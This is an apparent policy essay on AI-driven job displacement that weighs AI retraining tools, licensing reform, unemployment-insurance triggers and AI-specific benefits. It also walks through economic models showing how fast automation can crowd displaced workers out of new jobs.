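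R Street's most striking evidence is a study finding that less licensing could offset more than 90 percent of the harm that exposure to automation does to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder. The study was about robots, but R Street argues that the same mechanism would apply to AI. It may, but upward mobility is a different outcome from time out of work. Office workers displaced by AI may also look for different jobs from factory workers displaced by robots. And if a quarter of workers need a licence, licensing reform would do nothing directly for a displaced clerk who wants one of the jobs held by the other three-quarters.

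AI can speed up learning, but in some occupations the law determines most of the time it takes to qualify, so anyone who believes in AI tutors has a good reason to favour licensing reform. Suppose a licence requires 1,500 hours of supervised work and an exam that takes 100 hours of study. A tutor that halves the study time would save a trainee 50 of those 1,600 hours, or about 3 percent. If the state halved the supervised work, the trainee would save 750 hours.

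The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants workers to be able to keep their benefits when they change jobs, which would make it less risky to leave a job or go self-employed. It also wants to let people use money from health and education savings accounts to start a business. This would help a laid-off manager with a full account, but in a survey Cato cites, half of Americans said they lived paycheck to paycheck, and many of them presumably have little in such accounts.

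A government could remove barriers and still support workers, for example by cutting licensing requirements and paying for a displaced worker's exam. R Street expects that deregulation would have to come with safety-net changes that preserve people's incentive to look for work, but it rejects new retraining and redistribution schemes.

### What the tools would have to achieve

The case for AI tools is easiest to make if displacement is modest. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) reports estimates from the bank Goldman Sachs. In the bank's central scenario, firms adopt AI over roughly a decade, and this raises unemployment by a little over half a percentage point at its peak, or about one million people. Goldman treats the rise as temporary, caused by the time people need to retrain, move and find a suitable job. AI tools are supposed to shorten that time.

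The tools could also help people who lost their jobs for other reasons. If unemployment would otherwise rise from 4.3 to about 4.85 percent, cutting everyone's time out of work by about 11 percent would keep it at 4.3. Someone who would have taken 20 weeks to find a job would have to find one about two weeks sooner. An 11 percent cut is much easier to believe than a cut of two-thirds. In Goldman's worst case, where unemployment rises by 2.4 percentage points, the cut would have to be about 36 percent.

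AI tools can outweigh displacement only if they reach displaced workers, help them, and still help when everyone uses them.

Most of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 used it for free, so cost is not much of a barrier. But using a chatbot to write emails is different from using one to plan a new career. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers a talk by Cowen, who expects the winners to be people who are good at taking initiative and working out how AI works. Displaced workers who aren't good at this may be the ones who most need help. OpenAI is offering its certificates through employers such as Walmart, which reach people who already have a job.

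The share of displaced workers who use the tools matters a great deal if displacement speeds up. If displacement triples, the average time out of work has to fall from six months to two months to keep the number of people out of work from rising. The table shows how quickly users of the tools would have to find work if non-users still took six months.

| Share of displaced workers who use the tools | Average time out of work allowed for users |
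|---|---|
| 100 percent | 2 months |
| 90 percent | About 7 weeks |
| 80 percent | 1 month |
| 70 percent | About 9 days |
| Two-thirds | None |

If fewer than two-thirds of displaced workers use AI tools, the average time to find a new job can't fall to two months, even if every user finds one on the day of the layoff.

**Usefulness to displaced workers.** AI is good at explaining what people have written down, but employers also pay for knowledge that comes from practice. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of wages, finds that after the release of ChatGPT the return to schooling fell in the occupations most exposed to AI. The return to experience rose for people early in their careers and fell for those later on. This may be because AI competes with what people learn on courses and makes a few years of practice more valuable. If so, a 50-year-old who finishes an AI-taught course is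 at a disadvantage, because what she has learned is now worth less and she has no practice in her new occupation. She may also have lost her contacts. Many occupations depend on connections and unwritten knowledge that workers lose when technology forces them to switch, according to a Brookings paper on robots and occupational mobility (2026).

AI tools could still do a lot for people who can move to a related job and use some of what they already know. That argument is harder to make for the highly exposed workers whom Manning and Aguirre rate as least able to adapt.

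**Usefulness when everyone has them.** Congestion limits what better cover letters can do, because they don't add vacancies.

Some uses of AI would lose less of their value when many people rely on them. If a firm can't fill a post because nobody has realised that insurance clerks could do the work, a tool that spots the match gets someone hired without taking the job from another applicant. An AI tutor can teach thousands of people at once without slowing down, and a business started with AI's help may create work for others. But popular tools could also increase competition if they recommend the same kind of job to thousands of displaced clerks.

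### Whether past transitions were slow because people were

Critics often reply to optimists that earlier transitions took decades. One reader who commented on a16z's essay accepted its economics but wrote that "the gap is time", because its historical examples took 20 to 50 years. According to Time, steam power, electricity and personal computers took 20 to 40 years to affect work widely, while the internet and spreadsheets took 10 to 20. AI is likely to spread faster still.

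Supporters can answer that these figures mostly show how fast firms adopted the machines. If tractors took decades to replace farmhands, farmhands had no need to change jobs any faster, so the history doesn't show how fast they could have moved. This is a fair reply, but it also means the history can't show that people would have coped with faster change.

Supporters can also point out that the American economy has absorbed faster change in the past than it has faced recently. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) studied the mix of jobs over nearly 150 years and found that it changed most between 1940 and 1970, as farm work declined and clerical work grew. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the most stable on record. A return to the pace of the 1950s would therefore have a precedent, even if it felt like an upheaval to people who started work in the 1990s. Much of the earlier change may have happened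 as older workers retired and younger ones took up different occupations, though, and AI may not leave enough time for that.

Job turnover is already high. According to Gramm and Solon, about 5.1 million Americans have left or lost a job each month since 2000, or 61 million a year, and the number of new jobs has been slightly higher. If AI displaced 1 percent of workers a year, it would add less than 3 percent to this turnover, and three times that rate would add about 7 percent. But many of those 61 million people left by choice, often with another job lined up, and many of the rest could look for the same kind of work elsewhere, which is harder for a bookkeeper whose occupation is disappearing.

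Research by the economist Rodrigo Adão and his colleagues, reported by Chicago Booth, suggests that workers adjusted faster to the manufacturing revolution than to computers and the internet. Adão says the main question about AI is whether it will complement skills that many people already have or skills that only a small group has. Optimists can point out that people use chatbots in ordinary language, which is a very common skill. Adão and his colleagues think it is too early to tell which kind of skill AI will complement.

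Cowen is more relaxed about unemployment for a different reason. He expects government, higher education, healthcare and non-profits, which together make up 40 to 50 percent of the American economy, to be very slow to adjust to AI. If he is right, that slowness will give many workers more time to prepare, even if AI does not help them adapt any faster.

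## The position between them: targeted or automatic support

Most displaced workers will probably find new jobs without much help, but some will not. Someone who believes this has little reason to want either a large programme for everyone or no programme at all. She might favour targeting support at people who can't adapt on their own, or setting rules now that automatically raise spending if job losses grow.

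Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) predicts that AI's effects on work will be "uneven, not uniform", and recommends targeted, adaptive policy instead of sweeping intervention. This is more cautious than the Brookings framework that recommended using brakes, steers, buffers and shifts together.

### Choosing who gets help

Officials could use Manning and Aguirre's index to reserve support for the 6.1 million highly exposed workers in the worst-placed occupations. That would be cheap, but the index rates occupations rather than individual workers. If one in ten of the 26.5 million workers in the better-placed occupations has no savings and few transferable skills, the programme would exclude about 2.65 million people who need it.

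Edwards would base support on how long someone has been unemployed, whatever the cause of the layoff. Half of unemployed Americans find a job within three months, so she would start everyone on short-term benefits with job-search counselling. Only people who still had no job when those benefits ended would move to a longer, more expensive programme. She would also enrol applicants in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, because Americans often lose their health cover along with their job.

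Waiting six months before paying support would save a lot of money. If AI displaces 1.45 million workers a year, and half of those still looking find work every three months, about 360,000 would still be out of work after six months. Paying each of them $15,000 would cost about $5.4 billion, compared with $22 billion for paying everyone. The actual cost would probably be higher, since a clerk whose occupation is shrinking may take longer to find work than the average job seeker. By the sixth month, she may also have spent her savings or taken a delivery job.

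### Repairing the programme that exists

Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab doesn't want the government to guess who will need help. "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders", she writes in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*. She recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. If Congress had created subsidies for radiologists, it would have given money to a group that didn't need it.

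Gimbel would rather fix unemployment insurance. It already operates in all 50 states, and it pays out more when more people lose their jobs, whatever their industry. She gives little detail about how to fix it. One reader asked whether benefits should last much longer.

In *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project, Evermore (2026) calls for restoring the Employment Service, a public job-placement service Congress set up in 1933. She thinks most job seekers need help applying their existing skills elsewhere more than they need retraining. She also supports a bill by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Donald Beyer that would make every state offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits and replace at least 75 percent of a claimant's previous wages, up to a cap. Most states now replace about half, and in Mississippi the maximum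 benefit is $235 a week.

Evermore wants Congress to do this before the next crisis because, when the pandemic began, new unemployment claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million and nearly every state's computer system crashed.

### How an automatic trigger works

A **trigger** is a rule that starts or expands a programme when a statistic reaches a set level. Its designer has to choose the statistic, the level, what the programme will pay and when the programme will stop.

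The United States has had such a rule since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme pays extra weeks of benefits to people who have used up their regular unemployment insurance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026), the programme uses two statistics, each averaged over 13 weeks. The insured unemployment rate counts people claiming unemployment benefits, while the total unemployment rate counts everyone who is out of work and looking, whether or not they claim.

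| Who uses the rule | Level the rate must reach | Comparison with the same weeks in earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state | Insured rate of 5 percent | At least 120 percent of the average for the previous two years | Up to 13 |
| States that choose it | Insured rate of 6 percent | None | Up to 13 |
| States that choose it | Total rate of 6.5 percent | At least 110 percent of the rate in either of the previous two years | Up to 13 |
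| The same states | Total rate of 8 percent | As for 6.5 percent | Up to 20 |

For example, a clerk might use up her 26 weeks of benefits in a state that follows only the compulsory rule, where the insured rate is now 5 percent and averaged 4 percent in the same weeks of the previous two years. The current rate meets the required level and is more than 120 percent of the earlier average, so the state switches the programme on. The clerk gets the same weekly payment as before for up to 13 more weeks, as long as she keeps searching and doesn't turn down suitable work. The federal government and the state each pay half. When the state's extended period ends, her payments stop at once, even if she has drawn only three of her 13 weeks. No state has paid extended benefits for any week since April 2022.

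Anthropic (2026) proposes support triggered by AI disruption, although its main indicator is also the ordinary unemployment rate. At about 5 percent unemployment, the government would offer wage insurance, grants for training linked to employers, and tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits, add help for workers in the worst-hit industries, and make monthly payments to people who have run out of benefits or can't find a first job. Anthropic would also support rules to slow displacement at that level. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, benefits would gradually move towards a common amount instead of tracking people's old wages, and the government would need new taxes.

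This trigger isn't detailed enough to use yet. Anthropic wants temporary support to end as the labour market recovers, but it doesn't say at what unemployment rate support would end, or how long unemployment would have to stay high before support started. Ten percent is also a high threshold, which American unemployment has reached in only three recessions since the Second World War.

### A general trigger can miss the people AI displaces

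Suppose a state has a workforce of two million, of whom 100,000 are clerks, and its unemployment rate is 4 percent. If a fifth of the clerks lose their jobs, the rate rises to 5 percent. That is a disaster for clerks, but the rate is still well below the 6.5 percent needed to trigger extra weeks of unemployment benefits.

The same thing could happen nationally. In Goldman Sachs's central scenario, AI would raise unemployment from 4.3 percent to about 4.85 percent, too low to meet any threshold based on the total rate. In its worst case, unemployment would reach 6.7 percent, which is barely enough to trigger 13 extra weeks of benefits in the states that chose the 6.5 percent rule and far below the level at which Anthropic would lengthen benefits.

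Another weakness of the insured rate is that it counts only people who claim benefits. Equitable Growth cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics report showing that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied. The rate also leaves out graduates looking for a first job, which matters if AI reduces entry-level hiring. These graduates get nothing even if the programme switches on, because they have no regular benefits to extend.

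Defenders of triggers can answer that lawmakers could lower the thresholds and pay more people. The Wyden–Beyer bill would set the first threshold at 5.5 percent unemployment, both nationally and for each state, and would fund up to 52 extra weeks of benefits in a state with unemployment of at least 8.5 percent. It would also give $250 a week to people whom unemployment insurance doesn't cover, including new job seekers and the self-employed. Anthropic suggests also watching wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labour force.

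Even a 5.5 percent trigger would not be reached in Goldman's central scenario. Edwards's plan handles this problem better because it bases support on how long each person has been out of work. A clerk who can't find a job would get more help after six months, even if nearly everyone else in her state were employed.

### Proving that AI caused a layoff

Another way to reach displaced clerks is to pay extra benefits only to people who lost their jobs because of AI, but then someone has to establish why each person lost their job.

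Trade Adjustment Assistance had this problem from the start, because workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Equitable Growth reports that the programme received 26 applications in roughly its first six years, and officials approved none of them. Congress loosened the test in 1974 and gave officials 60 days to decide, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years. Even workers who qualified often waited months or years for help. From 2004 to 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, while competition from China eliminated as many as two million jobs in the early to mid-2000s.

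Proving that AI caused a layoff would often be harder than proving that imports did, since customs agencies record imports. A firm might cut its staff now and buy the AI software next year. Or a firm that doesn't use AI might lay people off because it lost customers to a cheaper competitor that does. Employers' accounts wouldn't settle the matter either. A firm has no reason not to blame AI if doing so gets its workers a larger benefit at no cost to the firm, but it will probably blame weak sales if blaming AI raises its taxes.

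The reason someone is out of work can also change over time. During the pandemic, Congress created a benefit for people who were out of work for reasons connected with COVID-19. Evermore recounts that several states asked for the reason only once, on the first claim. In the autumn of 2020 the Labor Department told them that they needed a reason for every week, so they had to ask everyone they had already paid. They had to treat anyone who didn't reply as overpaid, even people who had never received the notice. A clerk who loses her job to software in March might still be out of work in September because of a recession, and a strict AI benefit could leave her owing money too.

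Casar's proposed tax on AI raises the same question for the whole economy. His House bill, which Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, would tax AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text their models process, and fund jobs if AI caused mass unemployment. Congress would need a way to distinguish unemployment caused by AI from that of an ordinary recession, or would have to rely on an unemployment figure regardless of the cause.

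Equitable Growth proposes presuming that AI caused job losses in certain occupations. The government would list high-risk occupations, and anyone who lost a job in one of them would automatically qualify for help, with a deadline for approving it. This would be much quicker than investigating each layoff, but the list could be wrong, and one made ten years ago might well have included radiologists by mistake.

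Equitable Growth thinks it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more than a low-paid worker who lost her job for another reason. It therefore proposes improving support for all displaced workers and adding AI-specific help as a supplement. Deciding who gets the supplement seems the best use for a list of occupations, because a worker wrongly left off the list would still get the basic support.

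### Triggers act late and can stop too soon

A 13-week average takes time to rise. Suppose layoffs jump in January and the average reaches the threshold in June. A clerk laid off in January with 26 weeks of regular benefits won't run out until July, so the delay doesn't hurt her. Florida pays for at most 12 weeks, so a clerk there would go about two months without benefits before the extra weeks began. Delay matters more for training and counselling, because a state can't hire and train counsellors in the week the average reaches the threshold.

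The bigger problem may be that automatic support stops too soon. *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* reports that extended benefits switched on in all but one state in 2020, but switched off in 33 of them while long-term unemployment was still high. The insured unemployment rate can fall even when nobody finds work, because it excludes people whose regular benefits have run out.

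The comparison with earlier years would be a particular problem if AI raised unemployment permanently. If a state's total unemployment rate rose to 8 percent and stayed there, after two years it would no longer be 110 percent of the rate in either earlier year. The state would then lose its extended benefits, unless it had chosen the rule without a comparison and enough people were still claiming. If the rate rose by only a quarter of a point a year, the state might never qualify under the 6.5 percent rule, because a rate of 6.5 percent would be only about 8 percent higher than the 6 percent rate two years earlier.

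Defenders reply that the alternative is to wait for Congress, which has passed temporary extensions nine times because the trigger works so badly. In August 2020 President Trump created a weekly supplement by executive action. By Evermore's account, it ran out of money on 5 September, before half the states had it running. That December he signed an extension of other pandemic benefits just before they lapsed, and payments still paused while states reprogrammed their computers, work they can do in advance for a rule they already know.

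Congress could also fix much of what is wrong with Extended Benefits by dropping the comparison with earlier years and letting people finish the weeks of benefits they have started. The Wyden–Beyer bill would have the federal government pay the full cost. That should make states more willing to accept the programme, since 13 of them adopted a more responsive trigger during the pandemic, but only while the federal government paid the full cost.

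### What each side would have to concede

People who want broad support would have to accept that many displaced workers will get only ordinary unemployment benefits, because they can manage or because unemployment is still low. This fits the congestion argument, which already supports giving more help when many people lose their jobs at once. It is harder to reconcile with the argument that the winners should pay, because a translator who takes a job paying $20,000 less has lost the same amount whether unemployment is 4 percent or 8 percent.

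People who think AI tools will be enough would have to agree now to automatic support they don't expect to be needed. If they are right, unemployment will stay low and the support will cost almost nothing. Targeted support would be harder for them to agree to, because they would have to accept that some people will be stuck even if the average worker adapts quickly.

Gramm and Solon would probably object that temporary help can become permanent welfare. So far, though, Extended Benefits has tended to stop while people still needed it. But if Congress removed the comparison with earlier years and AI kept unemployment high, the programme would continue indefinitely. Opponents of new programmes would have to accept that risk to get a trigger that works in a long slump.

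## Why speed could matter even if the final number of jobs lost is the same

An automatic trigger gives more help when many people lose their jobs at once. That makes sense only if the same number of layoffs does more harm when they happen close together than when they are spread over many years. Two economic models show how this could happen, and a third gives a reason why firms might automate too much while displaced workers are still looking for new jobs. All three show what would follow from certain assumptions, some of which are little better than guesses, and none measures what AI has done so far.

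### A queue for new work

Levy Yeyati starts his November 2026 model with the spread of AI. He assumes that AI will eventually take over 35 percent of the work people do, and that a tenth of this change has already happened. Adoption then follows an S-shaped curve. It is slow at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again when only the last few firms remain. If *a* is the share of the eventual change that has already happened, the curve follows the rule

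speed of adoption = κ × a × (1 − a)

where κ, the Greek letter kappa, sets the pace. Setting κ at 0.3 gives his slow path, which takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, and setting it at 1 gives the fast one, which takes 4.4.

The displacement flow, the share of the workforce that loses its job each year, is the speed of adoption multiplied by 35 percent. It peaks when adoption is half complete, at 2.625 percent of the workforce a year on the slow path and 8.75 percent on the fast one. The fast peak is 3.3 times as high and comes after about two years instead of seven. Counting from the starting point, both paths eventually displace 31.5 percent of the workforce.

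Displaced workers then join a queue. How quickly it moves depends on **adjustment capacity**, the number of displaced workers an economy can place in new work per year through all channels, including courses and ordinary hiring. Levy Yeyati's formula for the number who get through is

M = Z(1 − exp(−ρ₀U/Z))

- M is the number of displaced workers who complete the move to new work each year.
- U is the number still in the queue, searching or retraining.
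- Z is adjustment capacity.
- ρ₀ (rho) is the rate at which each person would complete the move if nobody else were in the way. Levy Yeyati sets it at 1.26 a year, so the average person would need about nine and a half months.
- exp(−x) equals 1 when x is zero and shrinks towards zero as x grows.

When the queue is short, M is close to ρ₀ × U, so doubling the queue nearly doubles the number of people finding work. As the queue gets very long, the exponential term almost vanishes and M levels off just below Z. Each person's chance of finding work, M divided by U, falls as the queue grows. If the queue holds as many people as the economy can place in one year, and stays that long, the average wait rises from nine and a half months to nearly 17. If it stays at four years' worth of people, the average wait is about four years.

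Waiting workers can also choose **labour-force exit**, which means giving up both work and the search for it, for example through early retirement or disability benefits. In the model, each waiting worker gets a chance to leave every three or four years on average. She leaves if the benefits and free time, minus the trouble of applying, are worth at least as much to her as the pay she can expect from an eventual new job. A long queue makes people more likely to leave because they would have to wait longer for the new pay.

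Fast adoption also lowers pay in the jobs that displaced workers move into. Those who get through the queue all enter the rest of the economy, which starts with 65 percent of the workforce. Under Levy Yeyati's assumptions, adding another 10 percent of the workforce lowers pay there by about 9 percent.

### What the faster transition costs

On the slow path, 8.0 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26.0 percent on the fast path. In a workforce of 145 million, that would be fewer than 4 million people on the slow path and about 12 million on the fast path, even though AI takes over the same amount of work in both cases.

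Only the 26.0 percent is a result of the model, because Levy Yeyati chose the settings so that the slow path would give 8.0 percent. He calculated the 8.0 percent from a January 2024 government survey of 1,425 displaced Americans. The survey recorded who was out of the labour force at the time, so it may count some people who later went back. Exit rates were 4.0 percent for people aged 20 to 34 and 18.3 percent for those aged 55 to 67, but the November model treats all displaced workers alike. In *Too Old to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) lets age vary in a separate model and finds that an ageing workforce copes worse with fast adoption, because older people give up sooner and complete retraining less often.

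Wage statistics could hide this damage. In a simulation from the February 2026 version of *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati finds that fast adoption lowers pay outside the automated jobs for about 33 years. Pay in these other jobs eventually rises above its level under slow adoption, because so many people have left the labour force that workers are scarcer.

A faster transition also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati therefore works out how much AI would have to raise output per worker between now and full adoption for the benefits of the faster path to outweigh its losses. For total output to break even, the gain would have to be 12.0 percent in total over that period. About eight percentage points of that would make up for people leaving the labour force, and about four would make up for the time people spend between jobs.

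The break-even figure for welfare is only 7.2 percent, because people who stop working still get something from their time. Levy Yeyati values that time at 58 percent of the pay they give up, based on an experiment with unemployed job applicants.

He compares these figures with three outside estimates of the gain from AI. One, based on the hours workers report, is 1.4 percent, and the other two are the low and high cases from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, at 4.1 and 9.4 percent. Only the high case passes the welfare test, and none passes the output test. But the OECD estimates date from 2024, and AI has improved a lot since, so the gain could be larger. More capable AI would probably replace more people too. The gain needed to break even in welfare would rise to 9.9 percent if AI took over 45 percent of work instead of 35, and fall to 3.8 percent if it took over 25.

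In the model, one more layoff at the peak of the slow path also adds to congestion, which costs other displaced workers a combined 1.29 years of average earnings. The laid-off worker's own transition costs another 1.22 years. At the model's average pay of $1,420 a week, the cost to the others is about $95,000. If the layoff happens five years later, the cost to the others falls to 0.46 years, or about $34,000. Most of the drop comes from less crowding, though discounting explains some of it.

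An employer that pays none of these costs might lay someone off at the peak to gain $10,000, even if waiting five years would save workers far more. This calculation holds wages elsewhere fixed and assumes that the employer's gain from acting early is also a gain to society.

### The most important input is unknown

Nobody has measured adjustment capacity. Levy Yeyati uses a reference value of 2.625 percent of the workforce a year because it equals peak displacement on the slow path. He treats this value as a scenario and also reports results for other values.

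| Adjustment capacity (percent of workforce a year) | Gain needed to break even in welfare | Gain needed to break even in output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4 percent | 5.5 percent |
| 2.63 | 7.2 percent | 12.0 percent |
| 1.31 | 9.0 percent | 15.5 percent |
| 0.66 | 8.1 percent | 14.5 percent |
| 0.44 | 7.6 percent | 13.6 percent |

The required gain falls again at the bottom of the table because many people leave the labour force even on the slow path, so faster disruption can do less additional damage. At half the reference capacity, 24.4 percent of displaced workers leave on the slow path and 45.3 percent on the fast path.

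It is hard to say which row is realistic. For a workforce of 145 million, the reference value means that about 3.8 million displaced workers find new jobs each year. The main federal training programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, about 1 percent of that number, so nearly all the rest would have to find work in other ways, mostly through ordinary hiring. The 3.8 million looks small compared with the 61 million jobs that Americans leave or lose each year, but many of those openings go to people who already do the same kind of work.

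Levy Yeyati also assumes the shape of the completion formula and the 35 percent of work that AI takes over. Using another common formula only changes the welfare figure from 7.2 to 7.4 percent. The value of time outside work matters more. If that time is worth 30 percent of lost pay instead of 58 percent, AI would have to raise productivity by 9.5 percent to break even. If it is worth 72 percent, AI would have to raise productivity by 6.1 percent. The output figure is less certain than the welfare figure, ranging from 8.4 to 12.1 percent depending on how crowded the queue was when the government surveyed displaced workers.

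If capacity grows by 5 percent a year, the welfare figure falls to 6.5 percent. But for a further acceleration, to a transition of about 2.2 years, the same growth raises the required gain from 11.0 to 12.2 percent, presumably because such a fast transition is mostly over before the new capacity arrives.

Two simplifications in the model probably make speed look more harmful than it is. People don't get closer to retirement while they wait, so the model counts too many lost years of pay for someone who leaves after a long wait. It also assigns no value to time in the queue, although some people would welcome part of it.

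### Whether faster learning would clear the queue

Levy Yeyati does not report what would happen if each person learned faster, as they would if the adaptation claim were right. The next table shows how much the number of people moving into new work each year would then rise. The figures are calculated from his formula, with ρ₀ at 1.26, and are not results from his paper.

| People in the queue | Everyone learns twice as fast | Capacity doubles |
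|---|---|---|
| A tenth of one year's capacity | 88 percent | 3 percent |
| One year's capacity | 28 percent | 30 percent |
| Two years' capacity | 8 percent | 56 percent |
| Four years' capacity | Under 1 percent | 85 percent |

Suppose an economy can place at most 100,000 displaced workers in new jobs each year, and 100,000 are waiting. About 72,000 a year are placed at the normal learning speed, and about 92,000 if everyone learns twice as fast. With 400,000 waiting, more than 99,000 are placed even at the normal speed, so faster learning can add fewer than 1,000. Doubling the capacity instead would raise the number placed to about 184,000. Doubling both learning speed and capacity always doubles the number placed.

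A queue of four years' capacity is plausible within the model. Figures in the paper imply that on the slow path the queue peaks at about 1.3 years' capacity in the reference scenario, and at nearly four years' capacity if the economy can place half as many people. On the fast path, the queue reaches at least three years' capacity by the time adoption is 90 percent complete, even in the reference scenario. Layoffs over those 4.4 years add up to 10.7 years' capacity, while at most 4.4 years' worth can find new work and only about three years' worth ever leave the labour force.

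The table shows a single moment, so it understates how much faster learning could help over time by keeping the queue from building up. If displacement stays steady and below capacity, and few people give up, AI tools that double the learning speed would eventually halve both the queue and the average wait. But if displacement stays above capacity, the queue keeps growing until people give up. At the peak of the fast path, 8.75 percent of the workforce loses its job in a year and the economy can place at most 2.625 percent, so AI tools would not close the gap even if they taught everyone a new occupation overnight.

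AI tools therefore help most if they add training places and jobs as well as helping people learn faster, for example by doing the work of scarce instructors or filling vacancies that would otherwise stay empty. But the top row of the table shows that when the queue is short, public funding for more training places does almost nothing, while faster learning nearly doubles the number of people who find work.

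### Displaced workers who can't borrow

Speed can do harm even without a queue. When a technology takes over an occupation, the workers in it lose pay at first and recover some of it as they move to other work. They would like to borrow against their future pay, but few lenders would let them. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) show in *Inefficient Automation* that this difficulty in borrowing makes automation too fast, even by the standards of a government that places no value on equality.

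Firms use the market interest rate to compare money now with money later. At 2 percent, $1,000 today is worth about $1,104 in five years. A displaced worker who has run out of savings might give up far more than $1,104 of her later pay to have $1,000 now. Slower automation helps her by keeping up pay in her old occupation during the years she most needs it. Firms ignore this benefit because the interest rate doesn't reflect how badly she needs the money.

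Beraja and Zorzi fit a fuller version of their model to the automation of routine American jobs since 1980, so their numbers describe older technology than today's AI. Without intervention, automation takes 16 years to get halfway. Their preferred policy, a temporary tax on investment in automation, stretches this to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 6.5 or 7 percent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

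Workers in the automated occupations gain as much as they would from a 0.80 percent rise in their consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent, and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is small, at 0.20 percent. Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4 percent in an earlier draft, so the exact figure is uncertain. They report that the gain is larger if the pay gap between automated and other occupations opens faster than it did after 1980, which AI might well cause.

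Giving displaced workers enough cash while they are short of it would deal with the problem more directly and remove the reason for slowing automation. Beraja and Zorzi doubt that governments can do this. To help displaced workers as much as the tax does, the government would have to add $19,116 to the average affected worker's pay over the transition, at a total cost of about $1.1 trillion. They compare this with the $551 million that Congress budgeted for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022.

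Comparing $1.1 trillion with the trade programme's annual budget makes cash support look less affordable than it is, because the $1.1 trillion covers the whole transition. Beraja and Zorzi also convert the programme's budget into a long-run total of $27.6 billion. Converted the other way, $1.1 trillion is about $22 billion a year. That is 40 times the trade programme's annual budget, but the programme was tiny.

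### Firms that lose one another's customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes how layoffs cost employers sales. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces sales at other firms as well as at the one that laid them off.

Suppose ten firms sell to the same customers, and one of them can save $15,000 a year by replacing a worker who earns $50,000. She recovers 30 percent of her pay from other work or benefits, which leaves her $35,000 short, and she would have spent half of that with the ten firms. Together they lose $17,500 in sales. The firm that replaced her bears only a tenth of this loss, $1,750, so it gains $13,250 overall. But if all ten firms do the same, each saves $15,000 and loses $17,500 in sales. A firm that keeps its worker does even worse, because it still loses sales from the other firms' layoffs and doesn't get the saving.

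In the full model, each further task is harder to automate than the last, so firms may stop before they have replaced everyone. As long as they would automate some jobs but not all of them, the share they automate beyond what would be best for their combined profits is

ℓ(1 − 1/N) ÷ k

Here ℓ is the sales lost for each worker replaced, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder. A monopolist does not automate too much, because it bears the whole loss itself. With many competitors, each firm ignores nearly all of the loss it causes. In an illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, AI costs 30 percent of a worker's wage, and firms in highly competitive markets automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group.

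They propose a tax on each job that a firm automates, equal to the losses that automating the job causes the firm's rivals. In the example above, the tax is $15,750, enough to make the firm keep the worker. They find that two popular alternatives, a universal basic income and a tax on profits, would not change firms' decisions. The basic income adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not it automates, and the profit tax takes the same share either way. Giving workers part of the profits would help somewhat. A voluntary agreement among firms would probably collapse because each would gain by breaking it.

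Retraining and wage insurance also help by raising the share of lost pay that workers recover. If the worker in the example recovered 60 percent instead of 30, the ten firms would lose $10,000 in sales, less than the $15,000 saved. If displaced workers recovered all their pay, there would be no excess automation, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The model has only one period, so speed affects the result through the share of pay recovered, which is low when people lose jobs faster than they find equally good ones. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect this share to stay below 100 percent, because displaced workers in the past have had large and lasting losses of pay.

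The model is less convincing as a picture of a whole economy. It covers a single sector, and in its basic form owners spend none of their profits there and firms still sell everything they make, only at lower prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think adding sectors would make the problem worse, since layoffs in one would reduce spending in the others, but owners would also have more places to spend what they saved. The model's measure of welfare adds up wages and profits in dollars and leaves out what customers gain when prices fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the trap as a weakness in how firms compete and don't say it has already caused a crisis.

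### Slower adoption or more support

Levy Yeyati's results support helping workers at least as much as slowing AI down, provided the help lets the economy place more displaced workers each year. If it could place twice as many, the productivity gain needed to justify the fast path, measured in welfare, would fall from 7.2 to 3.4 percent. In the February version of the paper, Levy Yeyati recommended investing in retraining first and then letting adoption speed up. Training places do the most good if they exist before displacement peaks. He also suggested paying employers to retrain their own staff, who would then never join the queue for public retraining.

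That version and the one Levy Yeyati published in April with the Inter-American Development Bank both claimed that there is a single best speed of adoption, slower than the one firms would choose. The November version only compares particular speeds and gives no grounds for a general speed limit.

In this model, cash benefits make it easier to stay in the queue, so fewer people leave the labour force. Levy Yeyati uses American evidence on people who had been unemployed for at least 26 weeks, about 9.3 percent of whom stopped looking for work in a given month. Ten more weeks of benefits lowered that share by about half a percentage point, and related research found little effect on how quickly people got jobs. But each person who stays in a crowded queue makes the wait slightly longer for the others, so benefits work better if the number of places and jobs also grows.

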